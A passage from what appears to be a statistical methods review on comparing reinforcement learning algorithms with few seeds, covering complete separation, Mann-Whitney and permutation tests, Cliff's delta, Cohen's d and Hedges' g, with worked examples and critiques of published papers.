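The exact-match reward ranks last with all three seeds. If the choice of reward made no difference, each of the three rewards would be equally likely to come last with a given seed. The probability that one particular reward comes last all three times would then be $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$, or 0.037. This figure applies if the researchers predicted in advance which reward would come last. If they singled out one reward in advance but did not predict whether it would come first or last, they must also count the case in which it comes first all three times, which gives 2/27, or 0.074. If they made no prediction, they must count the cases in which any of the three rewards comes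 last every time, which gives 3/27, or 0.111.

Jayadas and colleagues report all three probabilities. They lead with 1/27 because the exact-match reward is the established recipe that the experiment was designed to test, and they chose it before reading any results. But they had not registered a direction, and a pilot with a smaller model had suggested that a different reward, the one with the 0.1 minimum, would come last. That makes 0.074 the better choice of the three, and neither it nor 0.111 is significant. A reader who suspects that they would have given equal prominence to a reward that came first with every seed can include that outcome too. The chance that some reward comes first with every seed, or that some reward comes last with every seed, is 7/36, or 0.19.

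The sweep also depends on when the comparison stops. The runs had different lengths, and if each seed uses all its available steps, exact match comes last on only two of the three seeds. A reward named in advance would do at least that badly by chance with probability 7/27, or 0.26. Also, each score is the best of roughly 18 to 31 evaluations on the same benchmarks reported in the table, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unevenly. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only the gap at seed 44 clearly larger than the inflation.

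The whole argument relies on pairing runs by seed, which is reasonable because runs with the same seed were trained on the questions in the same order. Without pairing, the scores overlap, because the best exact-match run, at 0.301, beats the worst run of each of the other rewards. A two-sided Mann-Whitney test comparing exact match with either of the other rewards gives p = 0.20.

### Separation without a better algorithm

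The minimum p-value of 0.0079 for five seeds per algorithm assumes that the two algorithms have identical score distributions. Suppose A always scores 3000, while B scores 1000 or 5000 with equal chance. Both average 3000, and each is equally likely to score higher in a given pair of runs. With five runs each, the scores separate completely whenever all five runs of B land on the same side of 3000. This happens 6.25% of the time, about eight times as often as with identical distributions. With three runs each, it happens 25% of the time. Adding runs of A doesn't change these rates, because they would all score 3000.

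Real comparisons can come close to this case. One example is a mature baseline that always reaches the same plateau, compared with a new algorithm that either finds a better strategy or gets stuck. Some of the robot comparisons are also close. On one forecasting task, the optimised robots had a mean error of 0.525 with a standard deviation of 0.003, while the unoptimised ones had a mean of 0.717 and a standard deviation of 0.137. If the steady algorithm had only an even chance of beating any given run of the other, all four of its runs would beat all four of the other's with probability 1/16, or 6.3%, instead of the 1.4% given by the test. A single entry with the lowest possible p-value is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, although this can't account for 21 of them.

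Separation proves even less about means. Suppose A again scores 3000 in every run, while B scores 4000 in 80% of its runs and −6000 in the rest. B's mean is 2000, lower than A's, but five runs of B all beat A with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Without a limit on how bad a rare failure can be, no number of separated runs can bound the difference between the means.

### How often must the winner win?

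Complete separation does support a claim about the probability of improvement of B over A. Call its true value $q$ and suppose each algorithm has $n$ runs. Pair the first run of A with the first run of B, the second with the second, and so on. If every run of B beats every run of A, then B wins all $n$ of these pairings. The pairings share no runs, so they are independent, and B wins each with probability at most $q$ (slightly less if ties occur, since $q$ counts a tie as half a win). Therefore

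$$P(\text{every run of B beats every run of A}) \le q^n.$$

No better bound exists without assumptions about the shape of the distributions, even though the argument uses only $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs. If A always scores the same, every run of B beats every run of A exactly when all $n$ of B's runs exceed that score, which has probability $q^n$.

The inequality turns into a confidence bound. Any $q$ for which $q^n$ is below 0.05 would produce the observed separation less than 5% of the time, so a researcher can reject it. What remains is

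$$q \ge 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This assumes that the researcher predicted, before seeing the scores, that B would do better. Otherwise, a separation in A's favour would have led to the same kind of claim about A, so the 5% is split between the two directions and the threshold for each is 0.025 instead of 0.05.

| Runs per algorithm | Lower bound on $q$, direction fixed beforehand | Lower bound on $q$, direction not fixed |
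|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

If the researcher did not fix the direction in advance, complete separation with five runs per algorithm is thus compatible with an even chance of winning, in line with the 6.25% in the example above. With four runs per algorithm, the lower bound on the probability of winning is 0.47 even if the direction was fixed in advance. This is consistent with the one-sided p-value of 0.0143 for the same data. The p-value is strong evidence that the two distributions differ, but they may differ in spread and not in which algorithm usually wins.

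For larger $n$, the bound is close to $1 - 3/n$. Showing that B wins at least 90% of the time requires 29 runs of each algorithm with no overlap, and showing 95% requires 59. If the groups differ in size, $n$ is the size of the smaller group. Running five seeds of A against three of B, instead of three of each, lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.10 to 0.036 but leaves the bound at 0.37.

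If we assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, we would estimate from the invented data that B wins about 99% of the time. Almost all of the difference between 55% and 99% comes from the assumed shape of the distributions.

### Cliff's delta at the end of its scale

Cliff's delta is the probability of improvement rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

$$\delta = P(B > A) - P(B < A) = 2q - 1.$$

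In a sample, Cliff's delta is the number of pairs B wins minus the number it loses, divided by the number of pairs. If every run of B beats every run of A, delta is 1, whether each algorithm has two runs or two hundred and whether the closest runs are one point apart or ten thousand. Cohen's d keeps growing with the gap, though it has other problems when there are few runs.

Delta cannot exceed 1, and the usual bootstrap interval for it also fails when the runs separate completely. The bootstrap resamples the observed runs, and in the invented data every resampled run of A scores 3300 or less and every resampled run of B scores 3400 or more. Every resample therefore has a delta of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, even though five runs cannot remove all uncertainty. Drawing more resamples cannot help, because none can contain an overlap that the original sample lacks.

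The zero-width interval is misleading, because changing two runs by 100 points each widens it to about half a unit. If the two closest runs swap scores, so that A's best run has 3400 and B's worst has 3300, B loses one of 25 pairs, delta is 0.92, and the 95% bootstrap interval runs from about 0.52 to 1. Even this interval is optimistic, since the bound $q \ge 0.55$ for complete separation translates to only $\delta \ge 0.10$.

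In their study of simulated flies, Minnick and colleagues give bootstrap intervals only where the two groups overlap, because at a delta of 1 or −1 every resample gives the same value and the interval would have zero width. When they compare flies with shuffled wiring to flies without a brain region used in learning, delta is 0.48 with an interval from 0.14 to 0.76. When they teach flies to avoid an odor, the trained flies stay a median of 19.6 millimetres from its source, while the untrained ones get within 0.15 millimetres. For that comparison, delta is 1.00 and the p-value is 6.8 × 10⁻⁸, with no interval. The distribution-free bound would have given a lower limit for delta. With 20 runs per group and a direction fixed in advance, $q$ is at least 0.86, so delta is at least 0.72.

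### Reporting a complete separation

Reporting only "p < 0.01, δ = 1" leaves out most of what a reader needs. For the invented data, a fuller report would include the fact that all five runs of B scored above all five runs of A, the exact two-sided p-value of 0.008, and B's mean lead of 500 points. It would also give a lower limit, at 95% confidence, on how often a run of B beats a run of A, which is 55% if the researcher predicted beforehand that B would win and 48% if not. Ten scores fit on one line, so the paper can print them all, including any run that crashed.

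The lowest run of B scored only 100 points above the highest run of A, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 158 within each algorithm. If both algorithms' scores were normally distributed with exactly the observed means and standard deviations, and the experiment were repeated with ten new seeds, every run of B would again beat every run of A about 81% of the time.

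## Cohen's d when the two sets of runs barely overlap

When every run of B beats every run of A, neither the Mann-Whitney p-value nor Cliff's delta changes with the size of the gap. Many researchers therefore also report Cohen's d, which keeps growing as the gap widens. It is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A}{s_p}.$$

In the invented data, the gap is 500 points and the pooled standard deviation is 158, so d = 3.16.

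The t-statistic divides the same gap by $s_p\sqrt{2/n}$ when each algorithm has $n$ runs, so $d = t\sqrt{2/n}$. Here that gives 5.0 × 0.632 = 3.16. For unequal groups, *Brain‐wide inferiority and equivalence tests in fMRI group analyses* gives $d = t\sqrt{1/n_A+1/n_B}$, so a reader can calculate d from any paper that reports Student's t and the numbers of runs. Extra runs make t larger for the same gap and spread but don't change d, which is the main reason for using d to measure effect size.

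Calculating d from a table of means and standard deviations requires checking which kind of standard deviation the table reports. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a study in which language models evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, reports population standard deviations, which divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, n, instead of n − 1. With three seeds, they are 18% smaller than sample standard deviations, so a d calculated from them would be 22% too large.

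### Small, medium and large

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, most influentially in his 1988 book on statistical power. He meant the labels for researchers who had to plan a study without knowing what effect to expect, and he took his examples from differences between people. The difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls has a d of about 0.2, and between 13- and 18-year-old girls it is about 0.8. Other fields have since changed the cutoffs. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* describes one scale for sport science and another for resistance training.

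The labels don't suit training runs well because the experimenter partly controls the spread of scores, which shrinks as each score averages more episodes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the standard deviation is 150 points between seeds and 500 between episodes. With the gap fixed at 500 points, d would be 0.96 if each score came from a single episode, 2.3 with ten episodes, 3.16 with 100 and 3.3 with 1,000.

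Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) met an extreme version of this problem in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*. They simulated 10,000 students working with an adaptive tutor and repeated the simulation 50 times. A correction to the tutor raised the final ability of a disadvantaged group from 0.884 to 0.972. Each repetition averages about 2,000 students in that group, so the results hardly vary between repetitions, and the printed confidence intervals imply a d of roughly 30. They decided that such values are not comparable with the usual benchmarks. They instead report a d of 0.83, calculated relative to the spread between individual students, and keep the repetition as the unit for their significance tests.

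The labels also don't distinguish between significant results when there are few runs. With five runs per algorithm, Student's t-test is significant at the 0.05 level only if d exceeds 1.46, so every significant result counts as "large".

### What complete separation implies about d

If two groups of equal size separate completely, t must be greater than 1. To see why, subtract a constant from all the scores so that zero lies between the groups. Every run of B is then positive, and every run of A is negative. For positive numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so

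$$s_B^2 = \frac{\sum x_i^2 - n\bar{x}_B^2}{n-1} \le \frac{n^2\bar{x}_B^2 - n\bar{x}_B^2}{n-1} = n\bar{x}_B^2.$$

The same argument gives $s_A^2 \le n\bar{x}_A^2$. The squared t-statistic is the squared gap divided by $(s_A^2+s_B^2)/n$, and therefore

$$t^2 \ge \frac{(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)^2}{\bar{x}_A^2+\bar{x}_B^2} > 1.$$

The last step holds because the two means have opposite signs, so expanding the square adds a positive term to $\bar{x}_A^2+\bar{x}_B^2$. Since $d = t\sqrt{2/n}$, complete separation guarantees only that d is above $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.82 with three runs per algorithm, 0.63 with five and 0.45 with ten. This bound can't be improved, because a single run far enough above the rest brings d arbitrarily close to it.

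Replacing B's best run with 13,800, as in the t-test example, raises B's average lead but lowers d from 3.16 to 0.77. By Cohen's labels, the effect drops from well above the threshold for large to medium. Adding 5,000 points to every run of B instead widens the gap to 5,500 points without changing the spread, so d rises to about 35. In all three cases, U is 0 and the exact Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.008.

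A very large d implies that the two sets of runs don't overlap. In a sample of $n$ runs, no run can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the sample mean, so two groups of $n$ runs cannot overlap if d exceeds $2(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.6 for five runs and 2.3 for three. Above that value, a larger d means a wider gap relative to the spread but gives no more information about the order of the runs.

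### Why d is too large on average

With few runs, d overestimates the true effect on average. The numerator is unbiased, but underestimating the standard deviation in the denominator raises d more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers d. An estimate 50% too low doubles d, while one 50% too high reduces it by only a third.

For normal scores with equal variances, Larry Hedges worked out the correction. It multiplies d by approximately

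$$J(m) = 1-\frac{3}{4m-1},$$

where $m$ is the degrees of freedom, $n_A+n_B-2$ for two independent groups. The corrected value is called Hedges' g.

| Runs per algorithm | Degrees of freedom | Correction factor | Average overestimate by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.96 | 4% |

In the invented data, g is 2.86. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* warns that some published papers use the wrong degrees of freedom. Five pairs of runs have only four degrees of freedom, so the correction factor for an effect size based on the standard deviation of paired differences is 0.80, not 0.90.

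*Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes* reports a simulation of 50 experiments with 5 to 10 observations each and a true effect of 1. The average d was 1.29 and the average g was 1.07, while the raw difference between means had almost no bias in nearly all settings. When the 50 results were combined with the usual weights, d fell to 0.98 and g to 0.89. The estimated variance used in the weights grows with the effect size, so larger estimates get less weight, which pulls the combined result down. For d, this roughly offset the upward bias. The same problem can arise when averaging effect sizes over a benchmark's tasks.

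*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends Hedges' g over Cohen's d for t-tests. Hedges' g multiplies d by a correction factor that removes its average error but hardly reduces its uncertainty. If the true effect is 1 and each algorithm has five runs, d averages 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Multiplying by 0.90 brings the average to 1.00 but only lowers the standard deviation to 0.72.

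### An interval for d, and what it implies about overlap

If scores are normal with equal variances and the true effect is $\delta$, the t-statistic follows a noncentral t-distribution, the distribution of t when the means differ. Its noncentrality parameter is $\delta\sqrt{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of runs per algorithm. The 95% confidence interval contains every $\delta$ for which the observed t falls in the central 95% of this distribution. With five runs per algorithm (eight degrees of freedom) and t = 5.0, d is 3.16 and the interval for the true effect runs from 1.16 to 5.09. With three runs per algorithm and the same d, it would run from about 0.5 to 5.8.

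Many papers use a simpler approximation, including *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations:

$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_B}{n_An_B}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_A+n_B)}}, \qquad d \pm 1.96\,SE_d.$$

For the invented data, this gives a standard error of 0.95 and an interval from 1.30 to 5.02, which is slightly too narrow.

Under the same assumptions, d also determines how much the two populations overlap. The area shared by their bell curves is $2\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 3.16 this is 11%. In the invented data, the midpoint between the two means is 3350. If the true means and spread equal the observed ones, 5.7% of all possible runs of B would score below 3350 and 5.7% of A's would score above it. The populations could therefore overlap even though the samples don't. The implied overlap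 ranges from 56% at the lower end of the confidence interval for d to 1% at the upper end.

For comparison, Colas and colleagues estimated the effect size between SAC and TD3 from 192 runs of each as 0.93 in favour of SAC using means and 0.80 using medians. Both are large by Cohen's labels, but if the scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.93 means that the two distributions overlap by 64%.

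Converting d into the share of pairs of runs that B wins depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Suppose one in ten of B's runs collapses and scores below all of A's runs. Five runs would include no collapse 59% of the time, and d could then easily be 3.16, which implies that B loses about 1.3% of pairs. The true figure would be at least 10%. This is a realistic concern because Berthelot and colleagues found crashed runs with 50 to 100 seeds.

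### Choosing which comparisons to report

Reporting only the significant comparisons inflates d much more than the small-sample bias does. *What Broke & Why* measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds and describes a 2-point gain as typical of published results, which gives a true d of 0.4. With five runs per algorithm, any significant result overstates this effect by a factor of at least 3.6. Under normality, only about 9% of such experiments would reach significance, and in about one in fifteen of those the worse algorithm would appear better. Hedges' correction cannot remove this bias, because it assumes that researchers report every result.

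The same thing happens when a paper tests an algorithm on several tasks and highlights the task with the largest effect. If the true effect is 1 on each of five tasks, the largest of the five observed effects will average about 2. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the effect size for every comparison they ran.

### When the runs have no spread

If neither algorithm's score varies between runs, the pooled standard deviation is zero, so d is infinite if the two scores differ and undefined (zero divided by zero) if they are equal. This is common with success rates, where every run may reach 1, and with deterministic policies.

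In Li and Shi's Atari experiments, d is infinite on Q\*bert, where the two versions had different scores that never varied, and undefined on Pong, where every method scored −21 in every episode. On RoadRunner, only one group varied. The fast model on its own always scored 0, while the version with learned vectors averaged 608 with a standard deviation of 29. The pooled formula averages the variance of 29² with zero and gives a d of about 30.

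Li and Shi report d only if both groups have a standard deviation above zero. They describe the values from other comparisons as "mechanically large" and don't interpret them. The rule is sensible, but it still allows comparisons in which the spread is tiny. Suppose B succeeds in every episode in all five runs, while A's success rates are 0.98 in four runs and 0.97 in the fifth. The rule excludes this comparison because B has no spread. If one run of B drops to 0.99, d is reported, and its value is about 4.5 for a difference of 2 percentage points. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids division by zero, but the result then depends on the constant. Printing the success rates themselves is clearer.

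### Very large values from a few seeds

In *Debate2Create* (2025), language-model agents debate the design of a simulated robot and its reward function, and reinforcement learning then trains each candidate. The paper compares this method with three others on five robots, using three seeds and dividing each score by the standard robot's. The 15 values of Hedges' g range from 1.66 to 20.38. The paper uses them as its primary summary, arguing that they are more informative than p-values with three seeds, and interprets a g above 2 as a sign that the differences are consistent across seeds.

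The paper also prints the score of each seed. In all 15 comparisons, including the two with a g below 2, every run of the debate method beat every run of the other method, so the exact two-sided Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.10 each time. The comparisons differ in the size of the gap between the methods relative to a spread estimated from three runs per method.

One of the largest values also does not match the printed scores. On Swimmer, the debate method scored 9.28, 9.47 and 9.29 times the standard robot's result, and Eureka, a method that designs only the reward, scored 1.02, 0.97 and 1.00. These scores have a pooled standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a d of 107 and a g of 86. The printed g is 20.04, which would need a standard deviation of about 0.33. Presumably the two tables come from different calculations. The discrepancy hardly matters for judging whether the method works, because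 a ninefold improvement is already convincing. The improvement also held up when the researchers retrained the best design five times, with an average score of 8,639 against 926 for the standard robot.

On Walker2D, two of the competing methods scored zero with every seed because the robots they designed could not stay upright. Welch's formula still works here because one group varies, although *Debate2Create* describes the t-test as technically undefined. The test amounts to checking whether the varying group's three scores differ from zero, with two degrees of freedom. Those scores are 1.18, 1.22 and 1.69, so the spread in the denominator of the printed g of about 7.6 depends mostly on one run.

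Ranking results by d can also reverse their order. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, simulated 80 agents whose cooperation a language model tries to influence, with and without rules that restrict the model, using five seeds per condition. This is not reinforcement learning, but the statistics are the same. All five seeds with the rules beat all five without them on four measures.

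| Measure | With rules | Without rules | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ethics score | 0.737 | 0.650 | 0.087 | 4.9 |
| Autonomy | 0.989 | 0.892 | 0.097 | 10.7 |
| Integrity | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.032 | 10.0 |
| Fairness | 0.983 | 0.879 | 0.104 | 7.9 |

Fairness has the largest gap and integrity the smallest, but integrity has the larger d because it barely varies from seed to seed. De Curtò and de Zarzà cite Cohen's threshold of 0.8 and call the practical size of the effects "overwhelming". A d of 10 doesn't show that a rise in integrity from 0.965 to 0.997 is practically important. They chose d as their primary measure because the p-value of 0.0079 is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests. But d comes from the same ten runs, and any value above 3.6 requires complete separation, so it adds little evidence that the conditions differ.

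*MAESTRO* (2025), a paper on training several agents together, labels a d of 0.81 from four seeds per variant "Large" and counts it towards "strong practical evidence", although the p-value is 0.476. The approximate 95% interval for that d runs from −0.6 to 2.3, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage. The printed p-values also don't match the printed U statistics. With four runs against four, U = 1 gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.057, and a p-value of 0.486 corresponds to U = 5.

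Counting episodes instead of runs produces the most extreme values. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) trained a second policy to imitate a smoothed version of a driving policy's actions and compared the two policies over 150 paired episodes. For the variance of the steering commands in one simulator, t was −620.8, which gives a paired effect size of $620.8/\sqrt{150}$, or about 51, in magnitude. That value describes only this pair of trained policies.

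Shamass repeated the training with three seeds in another simulator. The smoothed policy crashed more often with every seed, by 9.3, 3.3 and 2.7 percentage points. An episode-level test gave p = 0.013 and a seed-level test gave p = 0.137. The seed-level effect size is 1.4, well above Cohen's threshold for a large effect, but three seeds are too few to rule out a zero effect. Shamass nevertheless treats the increase as real, because it occurred with every seed and a separate experiment suggested that smoothing causes it by weakening sudden braking.

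### Alternatives to d

The simplest alternative is the raw difference with a confidence interval. In the invented data, B leads by 500 points, with a 95% interval from 269 to 731 under the t-test's assumptions. A reader who knows the task can judge whether 269 points would be worth having. Raw differences cannot be averaged over tasks with different reward scales, so some papers divide by the baseline's score. This fails when the baseline's score is near zero, and a percentage of a negative score has no clear meaning. Berthelot and colleagues report percentage changes relative to SAC. On their aircraft task, SAC scored −6,099 and the weakest other method scored 3,211, which the formula turns into an improvement of 153%.

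Glass's delta divides the difference by the baseline's standard deviation alone. It suits comparisons in which the new algorithm changes the spread, and when several algorithms face the same baseline, it ranks them in the same order as their raw gains. But it estimates the spread from half as many runs as Cohen's d. Five baseline runs give four degrees of freedom, so Glass's delta overestimates the effect by 25% on average, compared with 11% for Cohen's d. It is also infinite whenever the baseline reaches the same score every time.

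The Hodges-Lehmann shift is the median of all the differences between a run of B and a run of A. The invented data have 25 such differences, from 100 to 900 points, and their median is 500. The shift's confidence interval comes from the exact Mann-Whitney test, which is significant up to U = 2, so the interval runs from the third-smallest difference to the third-largest, 200 to 800 points, with 96.8% confidence. The shift is in units of return, and a few extreme runs barely change it. If the two distributions have the same shape, it estimates how far apart they are. Otherwise, it estimates only the median difference between a random run of B and a random run of A.

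The table shows the four measures for the invented data and for three altered versions of it. In the last row, B's worst run has dropped to 500.

| Data | Raw difference | Cohen's d | Glass's delta | Hodges-Lehmann shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 500 |
| 5,000 added to every run of B | 5,500 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 5,500 |
| B's best run is 13,800 | 2,500 | 0.77 | 15.8 | 500 |
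| B's worst run is 500 | −80 | −0.08 | −0.51 | 500 |

The Hodges-Lehmann shift is the steadiest, but in the last row it is still 500 points in B's favor even though B's average is now below A's. That would mislead someone who cares about collapses. Cohen's d is misleading in the third row, where it has fallen by three quarters even though B has improved. The raw difference is the right measure for a question about means in every row, but a single run determines it in the last two.

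A plot with one point per run shows all of this at once, and with five runs per algorithm it takes up little space. *RLDISCOVER* lists the score of every seed and notes that these scores change how several of its main results should be read. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the evolved algorithm reached the maximum return of 500 with two of three seeds. Its standard deviation of 69 comes entirely from the third seed, which must have scored about 354. On LunarLander, the baseline's scores ranged from −31.6 to 180.0 because it crashed with one seed, while the evolved algorithm landed with all three. *RLDISCOVER* describes this as the real improvement, more than the change in the mean.

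## How the tests perform in simulations and on real training runs

A test's stated error rate is accurate only if its assumptions hold, and data from training runs often violate them. Researchers can measure the real error rate by applying a test thousands of times to data for which they know the right answer. Colas and colleagues did this in 2018 with repeated runs of a single algorithm. In 2019 they compared six tests on simulated scores and on 384 real training runs.

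### Forty-two runs of one algorithm

In the 2018 study, Colas and colleagues randomly drew two groups of equal size from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah and tested for a difference between them at the 0.05 level. They repeated this many times for group sizes from 2 to 21. Because all the runs came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive.

Welch's t-test gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time when the groups were small. A bootstrap test had a false positive rate of about 10% with fewer than ten runs per group. The bootstrap test resamples each group's runs with replacement and computes the difference between the two resampled means, a thousand times or more. The difference counts as significant if the middle 95% of the results, called the percentile interval, does not include zero.

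Colas and colleagues attributed the excess false positives from Welch's test to the shape of DDPG's scores, which seemed to have two peaks. As an extreme example, suppose half of an algorithm's runs end close to a low score and half close to a high one. If two groups of two runs from that algorithm are compared, there is a 1 in 8 chance that one group has only low scores and the other only high ones. The spread within each group is then tiny and the gap between the groups is large, so t is very large.

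Welch's t-test and the bootstrap test can also disagree about the same data. In the earlier comparison of two versions of DDPG with five runs each, Welch's test gave p = 0.10, but the bootstrap interval excluded zero. With ten runs each, both tests found a significant difference. The bootstrap test was probably right with five runs, but it detects differences that don't exist about twice as often as it should.

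### Six tests and three shapes

The 2019 study covered Student's t-test, Welch's t-test, the Mann-Whitney U test, the bootstrap test, the ranked t-test and the permutation test.

The ranked t-test applies Student's t-test to the ranks of the scores. Its result depends only on U. The invented scores are evenly spaced, so their ranks give the same t of 5.0 and p-value of 0.001 as the scores do. The exact p-value for that ranking is 0.008, so the ranked t-test overstates the evidence.

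The permutation test uses the absolute difference between the two mean scores as its statistic. It divides the ten scores into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one. The exact Mann-Whitney test does the same with ranks. In the invented data, only the observed division and its mirror image have a gap of 500 points, so p = 2/252 = 0.008. If B's best run scores 13,800, the p-value is still 0.008, because no other division gives a larger gap. If B's worst run scores 500 instead, the gap between the means is 80 points. Every other division except the mirror image gives a larger gap, so p = 1.

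Colas and colleagues drew scores from a normal distribution, a log-normal distribution and a two-peaked distribution that mixed two normal distributions equally. They scaled each to a standard deviation of 1, and in some comparisons doubled it for one algorithm. Each algorithm had between 2 and 100 runs. To measure false positives, they gave both algorithms the same median for the Mann-Whitney test and the ranked t-test, or the same mean for the other four tests, and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. To measure power, they shifted one algorithm's scores by 0.5, 1 or 2 pooled standard deviations.

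### Why the bootstrap test fails with few runs

The bootstrap test had very high false positive rates unless the groups had more than about 40 runs. If every run of B beats every run of A, every resample of B also has a higher mean than every resample of A, so the confidence interval for the difference in means excludes zero. When the two algorithms are identical, every run of one beats every run of the other by chance one time in three with two runs each, and one time in ten with three. The false positive rate is at least that high, whatever the distribution of scores.

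When the runs overlap, the bootstrap interval is still too narrow. With $n$ runs per algorithm, the variance of a resampled mean is on average only $(n-1)/n$ of what it should be, because the resamples vary around the sample's own mean. The interval also extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, as if the spread were known, but Student's distribution requires 2.306 with five runs per algorithm. Together, these errors make the bootstrap interval about three quarters as wide as the interval from Student's t-test.

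The table shows how often each test rejects at the 0.05 level when two algorithms have the same distribution of scores. The bootstrap figures for three or more runs are approximations that assume normally distributed scores. The other figures come from counting arrangements of the scores and hold for any continuous distribution.

| Runs per algorithm | Bootstrap | Ranked t-test | Exact permutation test | Exact Mann-Whitney test |
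|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | about 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | about 14% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 | about 12% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

The bootstrap test's error rate is about 8% with ten runs and 6% with thirty. *Same or different?* (Bittmann, 2025) found smaller errors of the same kind in a simulation with 15 to 200 observations per group. With normal data, Welch's intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, while bootstrap intervals did so slightly too rarely. With skewed data, the intervals from all five methods contained it too rarely.

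### The permutation test's puzzling error rates

Colas and colleagues also found high false positive rates for the permutation test with fewer than five runs, and they advise against using it with fewer than ten. But an exact permutation test can't exceed its significance level when the two distributions are identical, because every way of dividing the scores into two groups is then equally likely, and at most 5% of them can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The high rates must therefore come from the way the program they used calculated the p-value.

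The most likely explanation is that the program counted only divisions with a strictly larger gap than the observed one. This would leave out the observed division and its mirror image, so the p-value would be zero whenever every run of one algorithm scored higher than every run of the other. Such a test finds a significant difference in a third of comparisons between identical algorithms with two runs each, and in a tenth with three.

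If this explanation is right, the permutation test's power with two or three runs should equal the probability of complete separation. The table compares that probability, calculated for normally distributed scores with equal spread, with the power that Colas and colleagues report for three tests.

| Runs per algorithm | True gap, in standard deviations | Probability that all runs of B beat all runs of A | Permutation test | Bootstrap | Ranked t-test |
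|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.461 | 0.456 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.122 | 0.229 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.593 | 0.801 | 0.626 |

A correctly counted permutation test would give zeros in all six rows. With two runs, the published figures closely match the probability of separation. They seem to include only rejections in favour of the better algorithm, because counting separations in both directions would give 0.38 in the first row.

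With three runs per algorithm, the permutation test's figures are slightly below the calculated ones. The ranked t-test also rejects only when every run of one algorithm scores higher than every run of the other, and its figures match the calculated ones. Rounding may explain the difference, because a computer can get a slightly different total when it adds the same three numbers in a different order, so the program may sometimes have treated an equal gap as larger. SciPy's documentation for *permutation_test* warns about this problem, and the function treats nearly equal values as equal.

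The explanation is inferred from published numbers, but if it is right, the advice against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs does not apply to a correct implementation. SciPy includes the observed division in its count. When there are too many divisions to list, it samples them at random and adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so the p-value is never zero. Exact counting is often possible even for larger samples. Mao and colleagues used it for a paired test with 32 seeds, which has more than four billion combinations of signs. Their scores were all multiples of 1/200, so they could count how many combinations give each total without listing every combination.

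*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a paper on safe driving agents, uses exact one-sided permutation tests to compare five runs of its own method with three of each baseline. It correctly gives the smallest possible p-value as 1/56 (0.018), down from 1/20 when it had three runs of each. The researchers chose the direction of each test in advance, but if they decided to add the two runs after seeing the first results, the actual false positive rate would be higher than the p-values imply.

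The test is exact only for the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) uses permutation tests to compare reinforcement learning agents because their scores often have several peaks. In its estimates from 30 runs on Hopper, most of the score distributions for PPO, SAC, DDPG and TRPO had more than one peak. The procedure's guarantee holds for small samples when it tests for a difference between distributions, but only for large samples when it tests for a difference between means. A permutation test with five runs can therefore give a significant result for two algorithms with the same mean because one of them is more variable.

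### Power on different shapes

Colas and colleagues write that all the tests have similar power, which is roughly true for normal scores but not for the other distribution shapes. The table shows cases in which the mean and the median shift by the same amount, so the two tests are compared on the same difference.

| Scores | True gap, in pooled standard deviations | Runs per algorithm | Welch | Mann-Whitney |
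|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Normal | 2 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Normal | 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Log-normal | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Log-normal | 1 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Log-normal | 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Two peaks | 1 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Two peaks, one spread doubled | 1 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Two peaks, one spread doubled | 0.5 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The Mann-Whitney test has zero power with three runs, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With five runs, its power is closer to that of Welch's test, but when scores are normally distributed it still misses some differences that Welch's test detects.

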